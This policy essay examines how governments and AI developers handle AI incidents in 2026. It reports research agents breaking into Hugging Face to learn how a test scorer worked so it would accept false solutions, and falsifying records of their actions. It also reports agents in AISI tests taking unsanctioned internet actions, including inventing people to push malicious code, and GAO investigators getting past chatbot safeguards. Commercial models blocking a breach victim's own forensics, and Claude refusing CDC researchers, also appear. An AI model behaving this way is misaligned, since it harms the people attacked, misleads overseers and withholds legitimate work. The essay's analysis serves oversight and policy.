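Hugging Face detected the intruders with software that uses a language model to pick out worrying signals from routine security data. It gave its logs of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions to its own AI agents and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. It then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to law enforcement without knowing whose model it was dealing with.

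Hugging Face did depend on AI developers in one unexpected way. It first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. That seems sensible for government investigators too, since commercial filters could block their work for the same reason. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security teams, but a victim can't count on getting such access during an attack.

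Tracing the attack required evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records but could not see what OpenAI's models had been doing. OpenAI had found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users but did not know that they were part of the intrusion it had read about. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

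If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, the police might still have identified it. The victim had good logs, and the police could have demanded records from the outside services where the agents kept files. But this would probably have taken weeks, and a more careful attacker might have left no server name behind. In the Medicare case, nobody would have started looking, because the victim didn't know anything had happened.

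### Containing the agents

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not stop them from attacking others, which only OpenAI could do quickly. OpenAI stopped the tests and cut the agents' network access on July 20. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked away the weights. It stopped all remaining training and use of the main model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. Although OpenAI had full control of its own computers, it took nine days to find all the versions it has reported.

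To do this themselves, officials would have needed to know which of OpenAI's many servers to switch off. They could have ordered the company to shut down everything, but that would have severely disrupted its customers and might have damaged the evidence. The outside services the agents were using would have been a more practical target. These included an account where the agents stored files and a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. A cloud provider can suspend an account or disconnect a rented computer without understanding anything about the model using it.

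Developers have much less control over models with openly released weights, because they can't switch off every downloaded copy and may not know who has one. A recent series of attacks on South Korean financial organizations included reported breaches at two banks. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the security firm CrowdStrike said a hacker from China had allegedly used several AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers. The hacker also reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. Anthropic runs Claude Code as a service, so it can close an account and search its own records. The developer of a downloaded model can't do either, so investigators have to work from the hacker's computers and the banks' logs.

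A government facing an attack by an open model depends less on the developer, but mainly because the developer can do less to help. The same would be true if someone stole the weights of a closed model.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Outsiders needed OpenAI's records to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

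The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the data they saw was from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They reported one important removal, of information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

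| Evidence | What the investigators had | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, with their written reasoning | Most had small gaps, and about 7 percent contained actions that agents had deliberately misreported |
| Main research model | No access | OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
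| OpenAI's computers | Data on request | No direct access |
| OpenAI's staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Depended on what the staff knew and chose to share |

The investigators tested whether OpenAI's data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Return visits also improved the data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, covering agents that had used the board. Both return visits led them to revise their report substantially.

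The investigators had more trouble reading the evidence than getting it. A single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

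Despite these problems, the investigation changed the accepted explanation. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) had said that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept false solutions. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required, and many agents had become confident that theirs was one of them. Removing impossible tasks might therefore do a lot to prevent similar attacks, whereas hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

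The agreement did not cover several important questions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they could not vouch for it.

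That report fills some of the gaps. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models it had trained to persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents into the attack. CyberScoop noted that the behavior emerged in May, more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI also says its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring if true, but neither METR nor Redwood checked the claim.

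METR had already argued for a more thorough investigation, in which independent researchers would find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behavior and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the METR and Redwood report as posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

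I think both the criticism and the investigators' gratitude to OpenAI are fair. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own investigation, though no law seems to have required it to. But it could have refused, or stopped after the first two days, and the public would have had a less accurate explanation.

### Deciding when to resume

OpenAI had faced the decision of whether to continue testing twice before the intrusion. On June 27, its staff let a suspicious test continue. On July 7, two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its internal systems, it restarted security tests. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

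Under OpenAI's new, stricter rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. In June, a test continued unless a responder had a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. OpenAI's review after the incident covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert for one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs, each with a 30-minute deadline. Staff who see that many false alarms will be tempted to dismiss a real one. Anthropic also uses AI systems to monitor its agents, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that the company was focusing more on whether these monitors can detect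 sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

OpenAI said it would restart work case by case, with tighter limits on networks and more monitoring. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the repairs, but OpenAI did not need approval from any outside body. At the Macondo well, by contrast, federal officials had agreed with BP in advance on the rules for reopening and could check BP's interpretation of the results. Doing the same for AI would require officials who could interpret the test results, and agreement on which results were good enough.

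### Does only the developer understand the system?

The July incident partly supports the claim that only the developer understands its system. Only OpenAI had the transcripts needed to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff also knew how they had set up the tests and which other models might behave the same way.

A developer can hold the evidence of an incident without understanding it. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or grasp what it meant. OpenAI needed a victim's records to recognize its own agents as the attackers, and outsiders revised its first explanation within five weeks.

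Some of this was ordinary disorganization, which a company can fix. A more basic problem is that nobody writes a model's behavior line by line. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the model does well on its tasks, so its developer can't look up why it did something the way a programmer might search ordinary software for a faulty instruction. An agent's written reasoning helps, and in July it was often very candid. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. Investigators may not be able to count on that in future incidents.

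If the developer has evidence that officials lack, a law or a contract can give officials access to it. If the developer can't explain the incident either, access alone won't settle the question, and officials might do better to have several independent groups study the same data. Officials should also be wary of a developer's confident early explanation, and shouldn't assume that a company is hiding something when it says it doesn't know.

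### How companies are preparing for a catastrophe

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately rehearsing what would happen after a catastrophic incident. They thought the most likely incident was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

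The companies' planning for a disaster seems to be largely political. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of the Axios article, reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Axios did not report any plans for sharing logs with officials or for deciding who could order a model's shutdown, though the companies may have such plans without discussing them publicly. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was working out who has the authority to pause a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI could usefully add a list of government contacts, given what happened to its email to Services Australia.

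Legislators need to learn about AI from someone, and it is fine for companies to explain their technology to them. But if Congress waits for a disaster, it will have to write rules quickly with help from the companies it is trying to regulate, much as Senator Aldrich relied on bankers to plan a central bank after the Panic of 1907. Some members want to start sooner. In November Senator Maggie Hassan, who is about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, said that one of its first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI's risks to critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026).

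## Bargaining between governments and AI developers

After an AI incident, officials would have to bargain with the developer for any help the law didn't let them demand. The developer can withhold its best models, its engineers' time and what it knows about weaknesses in its systems. The government can cancel contracts, refuse permissions, restrict exports and exclude a company from its supply chain.

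In 2026 the American government used or threatened to use most of these powers against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The dispute was over military use of AI rather than an incident, but it provides some of the best evidence so far of how much each side needs the other.

### The contract and the two refused uses

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's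 decision.

Anthropic could enforce these limits only as contract terms. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

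### Each side's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a largely technical argument in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He added that it might collect more information about Americans than officials intended if used for surveillance, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

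The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." In a memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

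Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious concern, because a commander can't wait for a company's response. But Amodei was also giving frank advice about a system's limits, which governments often struggle to get. Mixing that advice with a moral objection made it harder for officials to judge how much of the problem was technical.

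### The ultimatum and OpenAI's agreement

On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

These threats imply contradictory views of Claude, since one treats it as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have left Anthropic worse off if it refused. The government never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects.

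Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

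OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In July it said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like those the Pentagon had rejected when Anthropic proposed them. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to how Anthropic defended them. But a ban that only repeats existing law would place no new restriction on the Pentagon, and a company's summary of a contract isn't proof of what the contract allows. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater."

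### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
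| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March while the case continued. In August she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the main remaining argument in Michael's memo was that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company.

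The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law requires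 malicious intent.

The D.C. Circuit majority thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't alter the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That reasoning could apply to any AI developer, since they all train their models. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

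The government opposed the petition for rehearing on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

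That same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the company's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint covers much more than the two restrictions described in Lin's ruling.

### Access to models that find software flaws

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access.

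OpenAI's trusted-access program places fewer restrictions on vetted security teams than on ordinary customers. In September, OpenAI said it would use another program, Daybreak, to widen access to its cyber tools and loosen their safeguards. Restricting these models is sensible because attackers can use the same capabilities, but it also means that a company decides which hospitals, banks and ministries can use the strongest defenses first.

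The government showed in June that it could restrict access too. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive did not itself order a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying (quoted in Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

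Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to TestingCatalog, the company understood that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, but said the weaknesses this exposed were limited and also present in rival models. If so, the order singled out one company for a problem that others shared.

The administration lifted the restrictions before launching Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in July (SecurityWeek). A June executive order had required the Treasury to create the clearinghouse with security agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary (Inside Privacy). Anyone can report a flaw, and officials decide which ones to deal with first. Gold Eagle also coordinates searches for flaws so that several teams don't scan the same software (Cybersecurity Dive).

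Hegseth welcomed the chance to work "alongside top American innovators." White House officials confirmed that the innovators would include Anthropic, whose Mythos model would help find flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Several other claims about the government's use of Anthropic's models rest on press reports.

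| Subject | Confirmed by officials or stated by Anthropic | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos in government | Anthropic told the court that it had given government partners access | The National Security Agency, NASA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were using it |
| June suspension | Anthropic described the directive and its own response | The administration later lifted the restrictions |
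| Gold Eagle | The White House announced it, and officials said it would use Mythos | CISA was already scanning government software with Mythos |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Michael said in November that it was not in use for "war activities" | The military used it in the Iran war after talks collapsed |

The government did not bargain as a single party. In September, Michael reaffirmed the Pentagon's blacklist of Anthropic after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made comments at odds with it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and still be useful to the agencies that protect civilian networks.

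### How quickly the government could switch

Replacing Claude was fairly easy for office work but took much longer on classified military systems. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. More than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was September 30, seven months after the order.

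Most of the effort in replacing a model goes into redoing the work built around it. Someone has to test the replacement, approve it for secret data, connect it to other software and check that it still gives good answers. Trade associations told Lin that contractors faced reengineering products that included Claude. One of Anthropic's partners did switch to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, so switching is possible, but few agencies could do it during an emergency.

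The Pentagon had a good fallback in a contract dispute because it could keep using Claude while it tested replacements. Its fallback in a crisis was poor, since a substitute that takes months to install would be almost useless in an attack lasting days unless officials had already prepared it.

Models with openly available weights could give the government a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. They generally trail the best closed models, but a weaker model may be good enough, as GLM-5.2 was for Hugging Face in July. The government would still need people to run such a model, and the Pentagon would have security concerns about GLM-5.2 because a Chinese company developed it.

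In cyber defense, one developer's model can often replace another's, because finding flaws in a bank's software mostly requires access to the software and enough skill. Gold Eagle could continue without Mythos, though it might find fewer flaws.

A rival's model is a much poorer substitute when officials need to know why Claude did something harmful. Neither OpenAI nor Google has Claude's logs, training records or weights. If Claude ran on the Pentagon's own systems, the government would hold the prompts and answers but would still need Anthropic's training records. Once investigators had the evidence, another developer's model could help them read it, so they wouldn't have to rely, as METR and Redwood did, on a model involved in the incident.

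### Whether government favor offsets the developers' power

Anthropic seems to be about as vulnerable to pressure from American officials as Wells Fargo was in 2008. It is an American company, and the June directive shows that officials can disrupt even its foreign sales with a letter. Yet it refused the Pentagon's terms and kept refusing after the government punished it.

Anthropic did not give in, partly because the Pentagon's business was small compared with what it could get elsewhere. On November 19, with the designation still in force, the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The wider ban was a greater threat because Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin blocked it within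 a month. A developer that couldn't afford a long lawsuit, or that sold mostly to the government, might have given in.

Under the bargaining model, the talks may also have failed because both sides had good alternatives to a deal, the Pentagon with other vendors and Anthropic with other customers. A deal would have added little to what each side could get without one, so a disagreement over two clauses could have been enough to prevent it. In an incident involving Claude, the government's alternatives would be much worse, because no other vendor could explain what had happened.

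The government could still threaten to exclude or restrict the developer then, but threats are a poor way to get candid advice. Carrying them out against a critic may also make developers less willing to say what their models can't safely do, even to officials who may later depend on those models. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

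## Public testing, reporting duties and drills for AI incidents

A government that can't replace a developer may still be able to check what the developer tells it. It needs staff who have tested the models themselves, early notice when something goes wrong, and some practice at responding. Energy Secretary Steven Chu's science team had to learn about deepwater wells while oil was pouring into the Gulf. Officials can learn much of what they need to know about AI models before a crisis, and by December 2026 a few governments had started.

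### The British and American testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for dangerous abilities. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence."

| | AISI | CAISSI |
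|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A much smaller team with an acting director |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access to models | By agreement, sometimes with safety filters off | By agreement |
| Publication | Publishes findings, including its own mistakes | Had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 |

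Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The government hired a CAISSI director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

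Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention. Both could happen. In an emergency, it would help if the testers could reach the president quickly, but if their findings aren't published, the public can't tell whether anyone has softened them.

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models and access to test them, and to fine companies that refuse. AISI and CAISI depend on companies' goodwill, which is easier to keep in ordinary times than after an incident that might lead to lawsuits.

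### What AISI found in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test that went wrong. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

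AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

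Nine runs out of 43 is about a fifth, but this isn't a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate of misbehavior because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

METR and Redwood partly blamed the Hugging Face attack on the impossible tasks that OpenAI had set, and the test also provides a check on that explanation. AISI made a similar mistake in some runs, where a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Impossible tasks probably contribute to this behavior without fully explaining it.

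AISI could do this work because it ran the agents on its own systems and kept the transcripts, whereas METR and Redwood had to get theirs from OpenAI. But AISI needed the companies' consent for other parts of the test. Anthropic shared Mythos 5 only with selected partners, and AISI could switch off the filters against cyber misuse only because the developers treated it as a trusted tester. Without their cooperation, AISI could have tested only what ordinary customers get. It also has no training records of its own to show why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and says it is still investigating with both companies.

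### GAO's tests from the outside

Without telling the developers, GAO investigators used ordinary accounts in spring 2026 to test whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a plot to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, each chatbot's safeguards resisted at first, but investigators got past them and had usable information in less than 12 hours. Outside experts judged the plans feasible.

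GAO tested the products that anyone can use, so its results are better evidence of the risk to the public than a test with the filters off would be, though they are weaker evidence of how large that risk is. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured what the same investigators could have done without a chatbot. This is a fair criticism, since GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but GAO argued that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

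GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, and OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced the worst answers. Outside testers can check that claim without OpenAI's help. But they can't examine unreleased models, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that companies were using internally.

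### Laws on reporting incidents

Testing can't tell officials that an agent broke into a hospital's records last night, so some governments require developers to report incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to an authority such as the police |
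| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay," which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

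Illinois has adopted an audit requirement. An audit can catch problems that a company never noticed or chose not to report, but it comes too late to help officials contain an attack.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack might fall under that exception, because some of the agents falsified records of their actions. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't qualify under any category, since it seems to have hurt nobody. Even if it qualified, the report would have gone to California's officials, and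 someone would still have had to tell Australia.

The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or concludes that one has happened. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the breach after recording it. A 15-day limit could have cut two weeks from that delay, but it could not have made OpenAI search its old records sooner.

The federal government briefly had a reporting requirement of its own. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 officials proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before they had finished the rule. Both presidents could act quickly because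 neither needed a new law.

A federal reporting duty may return. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

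### Voluntary measures in Washington

In the meantime, federal officials mostly rely on developers' promises. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests. Access can last up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to other "trusted partners," so the government's early access may end well before the public gets the model. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory license.

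Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, which made the new process look not entirely voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI complained of inconsistent reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Officials finished a framework for the reviews by August 1 and planned to discuss it with developers three days later. But Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it.

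In September the White House's testing framework was still secret, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or confirm that it had taken place. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive," according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It's harder to justify keeping the procedure secret, because smaller firms can't prepare for a review whose rules they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this secrecy helps large companies, because the White House mostly left open-source developers out of its preview.

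On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee repairs. Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might one day consider that when deciding whether a developer was negligent.

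Earlier that month Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could be very useful in an incident because they would already know the companies' systems and staff.

| Measure | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | Framework finished but unpublished in September. OpenAI says it submitted Astra |
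| September accord | Signed, but as of November 8 the administration had not said how it would monitor it |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI, but in November companies could still limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with them |
| Super Intelligence Force | Established, with a report on AI's risks due within 120 days |

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. I think it still has a role because companies can't dismiss a public agency they dislike, as they can a hired evaluator, and because a public agency can advise a president on classified intelligence about an attack, which a private evaluator can't do.

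### Drills and reserve experts

The American cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. Participants in such exercises talk through an invented emergency and decide what each would do. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies attended, and about 150 people took part in a second exercise that September. CISA used the results to write a guide to sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. The guide includes checklists of what to report, but sharing is voluntary for companies.

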